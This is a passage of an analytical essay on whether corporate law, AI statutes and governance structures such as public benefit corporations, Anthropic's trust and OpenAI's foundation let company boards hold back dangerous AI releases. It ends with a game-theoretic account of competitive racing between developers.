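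Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the new 737 MAX without expensive simulator training. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required such training. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about the software. The FAA was poorly placed to notice because it let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. It approved the plane in March 2017.

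On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing began work on a software fix while the MAX kept flying. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

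In September 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, refused to dismiss an oversight claim by Boeing shareholders against the company's directors. At that stage, the court had to assume that the complaint's factual claims were true. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no channel through which employees' safety concerns could reach it. It also alleged that after the Lion Air crash, the directors accepted managers' assurances about the plane and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem. The court found that these allegations supported a claim on both grounds, the lack of a system for monitoring safety and the failure to act on a warning. The directors' alleged fault was that they never seriously looked into whether the MAX was safe, and the court did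 not hold that they had to ground it after the first crash.

The case settled before trial. Under the settlement, which the court approved in March 2022, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also had to keep a board committee on aerospace safety, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. None of the money went to the victims' families, because a derivative suit compensates the company for its own losses. The families had to rely on other claims and on Boeing's agreements with the Justice Department. In January 2021 the company had agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation, most of it to airlines. A further agreement in 2025 required another $444.5 million for the families.

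An oversight suit therefore depends on harm to the company itself. Boeing's directors faced a large claim because the crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars. If a product hurts people who can't trace the injury or can't sue, the company may lose nothing, and its shareholders then have no loss to recover from the directors.

### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Two older cases show most of what the oversight duty leaves to directors' judgment. The first followed a 2010 explosion that killed 29 people at a mine owned by Massey Energy, a coal company. Shareholders claimed that the board had let a dominant chief executive flout mine safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. The Court of Chancery found in 2011 that this claim was probably valid, because directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly having it break the law for profit, even if the profit exceeds the fines. But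 the judge declined to block Massey's sale to another coal company, and the right to pursue the directors passed to the buyer.

In the other case, shareholders of Citigroup sued after the bank lost billions of dollars on investments tied to risky American mortgages. They argued that the directors had ignored public signs of trouble in the housing market. Chandler, who later decided the *eBay* case, dismissed the oversight claims in 2009. Banks earn money by taking risks, and he thought it almost impossible for a court to judge afterwards whether directors had weighed a risk correctly. The business judgment rule is meant to prevent judges from making such assessments.

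Zurn quotes a 2022 decision that extends Citigroup's reasoning. Under that decision, how much a company spends on stopping criminals from harming it is a matter of business risk unless a statute or regulation applies. The judge in that case knew of no Delaware decision holding directors liable only for failing to monitor such risk, though he could imagine an extreme example. He was writing about crimes against the company itself. A board worried that strangers will misuse its AI model against the public would be, if anything, further from a breach, because less of the damage would fall on the company.

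A new lawsuit against Boeing's directors soon gave the court a chance to apply both cases. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries and the crew landed safely. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. Shareholders sued again. This time they could not say that the board had received no information, so they spent 95 pages on what it had received, including reports of inexperienced staff, defective parts, debris left inside aircraft and faulty manufacturing records. They called nearly all of it red flags, and accused the directors of approving a production schedule that the factories could not meet safely.

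Zurn, who had also written the 2021 ruling, dismissed the case in August 2026. The directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. She held that a report counts as a red flag only if it concerns something similar to what later went wrong and points so clearly to lawbreaking or serious trouble that ignoring it implies bad faith. Much of what the shareholders cited was ordinary business risk, and much was unrelated to the missing bolts.

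Zurn's treatment of one recurring fault shows that directors can meet the duty even when efforts to fix a problem have had little success. Boeing employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023, managers told the directors that the rate of these errors had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Because managers were still analysing the causes and retraining staff, Zurn concluded that they were addressing the risk and saw no sign that the board had to step in. She also treated the production targets as business decisions. The shareholders had not claimed that the targets were illegal, and their complaint said that Boeing sometimes delayed increases when it found defects. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) highlights the board's agreement to slow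 production to protect quality and safety.

A board that slows down on safety grounds can evidently use this in its defence, but the ruling gives directors much less reason to stop altogether. Yim, Cohen and Weiden take the view stated in their title, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm defended the directors, stress how much the ruling defers to boards. Together, the two Boeing cases favour directors who set up committees, ask for reports and record the discussion. These habits may well prevent accidents, but they do not settle what a board must do when the reports are bad and the product is still legal.

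### When a statute makes safety a legal duty

Whether a danger counts as a business risk or a legal one depends on laws outside corporate law, and some now apply to AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

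The European Union's AI Act is more demanding for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

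With no relevant statute, the board whose model might help someone build a biological weapon may release it after a proper discussion, because the chance that a stranger will misuse it looks like a business risk. But if the company's published framework promises that no such model will go on sale until certain safeguards work, releasing it without them would violate SB 53. The directors could not knowingly approve that, even though a $1 million penalty is tiny beside the revenue, because under the Massey decision they may not treat a fine as a cost of doing business. If they had no way to learn whether staff were following the framework, they would also risk a claim like the one against Blue Bell's board. Judges would have to extend cases about ice cream and aircraft to reach this result, but only slightly.

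However, SB 53 has each company write its own framework, and vague commitments are hard to violate, so a lawyer worried about oversight claims might advise a company to promise less. The statute also addresses catastrophes, so it gives directors no legal reason to check whether a chatbot is gradually making its users worse at thinking for themselves. Legislatures can also remove such duties. Strine described a 2025 push in Washington to bar states from enforcing their own AI protections. If Congress overrode SB 53, American law would again treat the same release by the same board mainly as a business risk.

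### Do directors owe anything to shareholders' other investments?

Most shareholders of large companies also own shares in many others, often through pension and index funds. If one company profits by damaging the rest of the economy, these investors can lose more on their other shares than they gain from that company. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to turn this into a legal duty. He argued that sensible investors diversify, so their returns follow the economy as a whole, and directors who owe duties to stockholders must therefore avoid profits that cost the economy more than the company gains.

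McRitchie's complaint relied on documents that a whistleblower had taken from Meta. According to press reports based on them, the company's research had found that more time on Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta did not act, he said, because it needed young users. The board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back its shares. He also saw a conflict of interest, because Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company and owned about $67.6 billion of its shares, so he would profit if Meta did well at other companies' expense. On this view the directors could not rely on the business judgment rule and would have to prove that their decisions were fair to diversified investors. McRitchie suggested that if the court thought this too great a change, it could try the approach only on companies large enough to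 affect the whole economy.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta's directors did not deny that they ran the company for the value of Meta alone, and argued that Delaware law required it. The judge, Laster (2024), agreed and dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. He admitted that no Delaware court had ever said so outright, remarking that "fish don't talk about water". In his view, the rule was too basic to need stating, but the leading cases made no sense without it.

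*Revlon* was among his main examples. Revlon's shareholders had offered to swap 33 million shares for notes, but the company took only 10 million, so most people who received notes probably still owned shares. A board looking after their investments as a whole could have accepted a little less for the shares to protect the notes. The Delaware Supreme Court treated that as disloyalty, since it counted only what people stood to gain as Revlon shareholders. If directors may not consider notes that their own company issued, it is hard to see how they could have a duty to protect investments in unrelated businesses.

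Laster also doubted that McRitchie's rule would work. Investors hold different portfolios, and he cited the law professor Richard Booth, who asked which investors directors should serve. Many also own bonds and other assets, whose value may move differently from share prices. Worse still, whenever directors held a large stake in their own company, a shareholder could challenge almost any profitable decision, and the court would have to determine whether the decision had hurt the economy.

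But Laster rejected McRitchie's claim that the present rule forbids directors to think about outsiders. He said directors "can and should" consider effects on society when these bear on the company's long-term value, because a company that keeps harming the wider economy may become a pariah and suffer for it. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor whose work Laster discusses, wants diversified institutions to use their votes to press for decisions that suit their whole portfolios, and argues that the business judgment rule would protect directors who went along. Directors may therefore be able to do much of what McRitchie wanted, but they have no duty to do it.

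People who want a stronger duty can write one into a company's charter. Laster notes that Delaware's corporate statute lets a charter direct the board to serve diversified shareholders. This is easiest when founders are writing the first charter. At an established company, the board normally has to propose the change and shareholders have to approve it, and at Meta no such change could pass without Zuckerberg's votes.

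### Would shareholders' own losses be enough?

Some people think that, for the worst dangers, a board that cares only about shareholder value already has enough reason to stop, because a catastrophe would ruin shareholders along with everyone else. This is partly true, since directors may hold a product back to keep a disaster from ruining the company.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what their shares are worth, but nobody can make them pay the company's remaining debts to its victims. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $100 billion. Shareholders would lose at most the whole $1 trillion company, so their expected loss through their shares is at most $10 billion. The other $90 billion or more falls on people who have no vote and may never receive compensation. If the model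 would otherwise add $30 billion to the company's value, releasing it leaves shareholders at least $20 billion better off on average. Society is $70 billion worse off, unless customers gain enough from the model to make up the difference.

Limited liability also weakens the case for safeguards. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening, an emergency system that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would be worth $80 billion to society (1% of the $8 trillion saved), even if it made the disaster no less likely. It could be worth nothing to shareholders, because the company would be bankrupt either way. Once the possible harm exceeds the company's value, owning its shares gives investors no reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

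Diversified investors would bear more of the damage. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, and the disaster would also wipe out $4 trillion of value at other companies. The fund's share of the $30 billion gain is $300 million and its expected loss on the AI company is $100 million, so as an investor in that company alone it should favour release. But its expected loss on its other shares is $400 million, which turns a gain of $200 million into a loss of $200 million. McRitchie wanted directors to count these losses at other companies, but Laster's ruling ties their duty to investors' interests in the directors' own company. Even McRitchie's approach would leave out harm to people who own no shares.

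The argument seems no stronger when the danger is human extinction rather than bankruptcy, even though shareholders would lose their lives as well as their money. Laster holds that directors owe duties to stockholders as stockholders of the company and "not in any other capacities they may have", so a shareholder's survival seems to count towards the duty only so far as the company's value depends on it. A 1% chance of extinction would then weigh no more than a 1% chance of bankruptcy, or $10 billion in this example.

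A judge is unlikely to punish a board for refusing to release a product that might cause human extinction. Extinction would leave the company with no customers and no long-term value, so the directors would have a good business reason for stopping. But they would have to believe the danger was real and choose to act on it. If they sincerely put the chance of extinction at 1%, found no law against the release and judged the profits worth the risk to the company, a shareholder would have great difficulty proving that they had breached any duty by going ahead.

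## Do public benefit corporations and mission trusts make restraint easier?

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can hold a product back if they honestly believe this serves shareholders. Founders who want directors to be free to put safety first even without that belief can form a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors may openly choose the safer and less profitable course, but the law rarely requires them to, and they still depend on whoever elects them. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore each given the power to choose most or all of their directors to a body that is supposed to put the company's mission first.

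### What the Delaware statute allows

A public benefit corporation's charter must name at least one public benefit it will promote. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Section 362 defines public benefit to include reducing harm, so a company can make preventing accidents part of its purpose.

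The statute doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. A director meets the duty to balance them by making an informed and disinterested decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest. If a director without a conflict still gets the balance wrong, this does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides that it does. An exculpation clause would therefore normally protect that director from paying damages.

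Suppose the earlier board's AI model, which would earn $600 million, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $15 billion and everyone together $200 billion. Releasing the model would leave shareholders $450 million better off on average, so the directors of an ordinary company could not openly withhold it for the sake of strangers. The directors of a PBC could withhold it, but they could also release it. Although the expected harm is $2 billion, they would almost certainly have met their duty if they had studied the risk and sincerely thought that customers would gain more than that.

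The people a disaster would hurt cannot enforce the balancing duty, because section 365 gives them no claim on the directors. Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so about 22,500 shares would be enough. If the company were unlisted, shareholders would need the full 2%, worth roughly $30 billion at the same price. A shareholder could argue that the board had neglected either safety or profit, but investors who have lost money on a delay have the stronger reason to pay for a lawsuit.

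A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

### The first court ruling

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts did not rule on the duties of a PBC's directors until 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. (Their law firm advised Anthropic on its share sale.) A private PBC borrowed money from two existing investors, who could convert the debt into shares and raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, complaining mainly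 that it had not properly looked for better offers.

The judge, Nathan Cook, dismissed the suit, holding that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price for shareholders does not bind a PBC's directors in the usual way when they sell control. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* explains that a duty to maximise price would contradict the statute's duty to balance. Cook also read the statutory protection generously: an informed and disinterested decision is protected unless it amounts to waste, which is among the hardest things for a shareholder to prove.

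If the company with two cash bidders in the earlier example were a PBC, its board could therefore turn down the $22 billion offer, accept $21 billion from the buyer who will keep the dangerous model off the market, and say why.

The shareholders in Cook's case did not claim that the directors had neglected the public benefit. No reported decision has yet held a PBC's directors liable for that, and under Cook's reading such a claim would be very hard to win. A PBC board that releases a model of doubtful safety after a proper discussion is therefore about as well protected from shareholder suits as one that withholds it.

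A company can also give up PBC status easily. Since 2020, Delaware has let a PBC become an ordinary corporation with the approval of its board and a simple majority of its shares; the law previously required two-thirds. A PBC whose investors hold most of the votes therefore keeps its public purpose only as long as they support it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada PBC, and CNBC later reported that it had dropped the status by May 2024 without a public announcement.

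### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains why the company did not think PBC status was enough. The form lets directors consider the public but gives them no incentive to, since the public does not elect them. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds special Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let the trustees elect and remove directors. John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and his co-authors defended the design as a way of fine-tuning the PBC form in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At that time the trust could choose one of five directors and was due to choose three later.

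The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes the rest of the structure as the company prepared for such a sale in October 2026. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which together have the remaining 49.9%. Large business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which earn the same profits but normally carry no vote.

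*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a warning in the filing that the votes of Class A holders will usually not affect the result. This removes the pressure that Strine thinks wears down well-meaning business leaders, because investors who object to a delay cannot vote anyone out. The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but doing so will not reduce their votes.

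The founders' control has two weak points. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shares, so public investors would decide if the founders split over safety. The share also lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Public investors would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four, because its share has no expiry date.

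Employees other than the founders receive another class of shares, Class E, which has no right to profits and votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the plan would give staff tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the Class E votes matter a great deal. Employees may be the most likely to notice that a model is unsafe, but many of them also own ordinary shares that would fall in value if the trust held the model back.

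It was hard to judge the trust's strength before the filing. A few days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the terms governing the trust were still undisclosed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a writer using the name loops (2026) had found no way in the charter then in force for other shareholders to abolish the trust's share without the trust's consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about an earlier charter, had reached the same conclusion and expressed some surprise at it. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and loops supposed that this power lay in the unpublished trust agreement.

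Outside investors cannot easily remove the trust, but insiders probably can if they agree to. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, also finds that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. The design protects restraint well against impatient stock market investors, but much less well if the founders and most of the staff want to go ahead and only the trustees want to stop.

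The trust has also been slow to use its power. One of the directors it chose resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and under the charter at the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. For about five months, he could have won a vote on a disputed release even if every director chosen by the trust opposed him.

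### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told investors in a filing that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests. It described its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Lichtenberg notes that the company also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These statements help a cautious board legally, because anyone who bought shares after reading them would struggle to argue later that the company had promised to put profit first.

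Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was disappointed by the rest of the filing. He thinks it plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. As he reads it, Anthropic would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research.

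Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so its statements to investors were an imperfect guide to what it would do. Lawyers usually write such documents to avoid promises that shareholders could enforce. Still, directors could quote the passages about losing to competitors to justify a fast release, or the ones about humanity to justify caution.

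### OpenAI from capped profits to the 2023 crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, kept the nonprofit's board in charge of it, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The board owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. On paper, it was freer to stop than the board of almost any other company, because investors could not elect or dismiss its members.

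On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell some of their shares at a high price, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire them. Altman returned after four days. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

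There is little evidence that the crisis was a case of safety losing to money, though it is often described that way. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the firing. The board was not trying to stop a particular product, and it explained itself so poorly that employees had little reason to take its side. A board that published alarming test results might keep more of its staff. The episode does show that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if the people and money can follow him to another company within a week.

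OpenAI's profit cap did not last either. Weiss objects that caps can give investors a reason to oppose a safety feature whose possible gains they would not share, but this may have mattered less than the difficulty of raising money under a cap. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round, but it could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This condition allowed SoftBank to put pressure on the board without winning a vote.

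### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would mainly give away money and have little control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated for the nonprofit to have more control. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a PBC controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation owns 26% of the company, and a memorandum with California's attorney general preserves the foundation's right to appoint and remove every director.

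Two of the conditions bear directly on restraint. When OpenAI's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the PBC statute, which only lets directors rank safety above profit. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

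These conditions come closer to a duty to stop than anything in Delaware's corporate statute, and state officials can enforce them without owning shares. But directors have to decide which questions count as safety questions, and the mission can support releasing a system as well as holding it back. A director could sincerely believe that an early release helps humanity because it keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals, and could approve it without considering shareholders at all.

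The people applying the conditions are also close to the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, prefers the final settlement to the earlier proposals, but notes that many foundation directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some effort to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's meetings without a vote. The foundation still becomes richer when the company does, unlike Anthropic's trust, which owns nothing that would rise in value.

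Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued over its move towards profit. He argued that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place without settling whether the company had broken its promises. It also showed how few people can enforce a charity's mission. Even Musk, who had a donor's claim, a large fortune and a rival company that stood to gain, did not get a ruling on the main question. In practice, enforcement falls to the two attorneys general.

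### How other AI companies compare

Most of the other large American AI developers are ordinary corporations, and the founders hold most of the votes in three of the four below.

| Company | Legal form | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders hold 50.1% of general votes |
| OpenAI | PBC | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director |
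| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, with a majority |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | No controlling shareholder |

A founder's control can protect restraint as well as a trust does, if the founder wants restraint. Zuckerberg could withhold a model for a year and nobody could vote him out, although minority shareholders could still sue if he openly did it at their expense. He could also release a model against the advice of every other director and replace those who objected. A trust is meant to make the decision depend less on one person's views. Microsoft's directors have neither kind of protection, and large institutional investors could remove them if a long delay hurt the share price.

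### Can guardians be trusted with the mission?

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied such "mission guardians" with his co-author Reiter, doubts that OpenAI's new structure has solved the problem. He told Fortune (2026) that the current directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Altman chose the current board, and nearly every foundation director also sits on it. Fried doesn't expect them to do anything wild soon, and he thinks OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement matters little. He worries more about the directors who will succeed them over several decades.

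His example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission, and the board's members largely chose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Unilever, which had not expected such a decision when it signed the agreement, sold the Israeli business to a local company that would continue the sales, and the independent board sued Unilever.

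Unilever found that it could not control the guardians, who in turn could not control the business because Unilever owned the assets and could sell them. AI companies have copied part of the arrangement. Zinner reports that Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. If the trustees become careless, or too timid to approve anything, nobody outside the trust can easily correct them.

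Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Four of the places are filled, by a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist who advises the government. All are used to weighing public risks, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees might quickly spot a chief executive who was misleading the board, but they might have to rely on Anthropic's staff to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

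Another criticism is that a company with social aims will slide towards pure profit-seeking even if its guardians are honest. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift". Suppose a company gives up $10 a share in value to avoid polluting a river. A bidder who does not care about the river can offer $5 a share more than the market price, and each small shareholder has good reason to accept, since one person's refusal would not save the river. A 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, applied the idea to AI companies and cast doubt on whether structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's would prevent it.

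Anthropic's share classes block this route, because a bidder could buy every Class A share and still control neither the founders' votes nor the trust's. Any drift from the mission would have to come through the people who already run the company. Founders might gradually persuade themselves that each release is necessary, and trustees who depend on them for information might agree. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that the trust is meant to act against people with enormous incentives to get their way, and that a badly drafted agreement could leave it powerless even if nobody intended that.

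Morley and his co-authors have the stronger argument about board elections. In an ordinary company, or a PBC whose investors elect the directors, a board majority that wants to stop can lose its seats at the next election. Anthropic's trust, whatever its other faults, removes that threat for four of the seven directors. The critics are right that this protects directors who already want to be cautious but does little to make other directors cautious.

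### Who could stop a release?

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model next week, and some staff think the tests show it is too dangerous. The trustees cannot directly forbid the release, because the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The board could forbid it by majority vote, and the trust's four directors are a majority if all four seats are filled and they agree. But the question has to reach the board first, and Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that reserves such a decision for it.

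If the board refused to act, the trustees could replace their four directors with people who would, but they would need to know about the dispute in time. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. An earlier version gave the trust only five days' notice of a change of control. These examples don't cover an ordinary product launch, so the trustees might first learn of the release from the news.

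Directors who say no are harder to remove at Anthropic than at most companies. Neither shareholders nor the chief executive can remove the trust's directors. To do so, the founders would have to persuade the trustees, wait for friendlier ones, or join with employees to overrule the trust. If Amodei wanted to wait and the trust's directors did not, they could replace him as chief executive, though he might keep his board seat through the founders' votes.

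At OpenAI, a group of staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. The safety committee can then overrule that decision. The committee has the clearer legal power, since it can halt a release without first replacing anyone, but its members are easier to remove. They are foundation directors, and the decision to replace them would presumably belong to the foundation's board, most of whose members also help run the company. The attorneys general would probably object if the foundation dismissed the committee for stopping a dangerous model, but by then the model could be on sale.

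Neither the trust nor the safety committee is known to have blocked a release against management's wishes. They may have had no reason to, or may have settled their objections in private. Aprill says it is very hard to know how well a company is governed, because it has to disclose little. It would help if both companies disclosed each time the trust or the committee asked for a delay, and what happened next.

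### Pressure from suppliers and staff

A charter governs voting, but some of the people with the most influence over an AI company don't need votes to exert it. Weiss made this point about those who supply money and computing power. Citing Anthropic's accounts, Zinner reports that the company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. A long pause would cut revenue while the company still owed these payments.

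Several of the companies that will receive this money are also shareholders. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, mostly without voting rights. Google has also agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if certain conditions are met, and other suppliers have contractual rights if Anthropic does not pay its rent. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

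The share sale made the company less dependent on them for now. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from it, which would cover the coming year's commitments even if the company earned nothing, but would not cover its other costs for long. That gives its directors more practical freedom to delay a model than they had in the summer. The sale also lets thousands of employees check the value of their shares daily, and they could move to a competitor if a delay lasted too long.

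## How can competition push firms past a limit they would all prefer to keep?

Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of AI model for a market worth 100 in profit. If both finish their safety work before release, they share the market and earn 50 each. If only one of them does the work, the other releases first and earns 80, which leaves 20 for the careful company. If both skip the work, neither gets ahead and they share the market equally again. But each company that skips it adds a probability *h* of an accident that wipes out both of them. (These are made-up figures.)

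Let *h* be 10%. If a company skips the work while its rival does it, the company has a 90% chance of earning 80, an average of 72. It would have earned 50 by doing the work. If the rival skips the work, there is already a 10% chance of an accident, so a company that does the work has a 90% chance of earning 20, an average of 18. If it skips the work too, the chance of an accident rises to 20%, but the company regains its half of the market and earns an average of 40.

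| | Rival does the safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company does the safety work | Company 50, rival 50 | Company 18, rival 72 |
| Company skips it | Company 72, rival 18 | Company 40, rival 40 |

Each company does better by skipping the work, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and end up with 40 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had done it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

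Skipping the work pays unless an accident is very likely. If the rival is careful, skipping pays when 80 × (1 − *h*) is more than 50, which is true for any *h* below 37.5%. If the rival is careless, skipping pays when 50 × (1 − 2*h*) is more than 20 × (1 − *h*), which gives the same cut-off. At an *h* of 35%, both companies would still skip the work. The chance of an accident would then be 70%, and each company could expect to earn 15.

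The figures in the table leave out effects on people outside the two companies, so an accident that also killed a million of them would not change the figures. Removing any duty on directors to maximise profit would not change them either.

Some heads of AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get, and neither man committed his company to a pause.

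### From patent races to AI races

Economists first built models of this kind to study patents. Around 1980, several asked how the number of competitors affects the speed of research when the first firm to finish takes the prize. In these early models, each firm chose its research spending once. Later models, including one that Drew Fudenberg published with three co-authors in 1983, let firms watch each other's progress and respond to it. A firm could then overtake the leader, or give up when it fell too far behind.

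A firm that loses a patent race has wasted its research money, but the public still gets the invention, probably sooner because of the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in their model, unlike in older work on patent races, research by either firm creates a danger of disaster for both, so speed can be bad for the racing firms themselves.

### More teams, more hostility and more information

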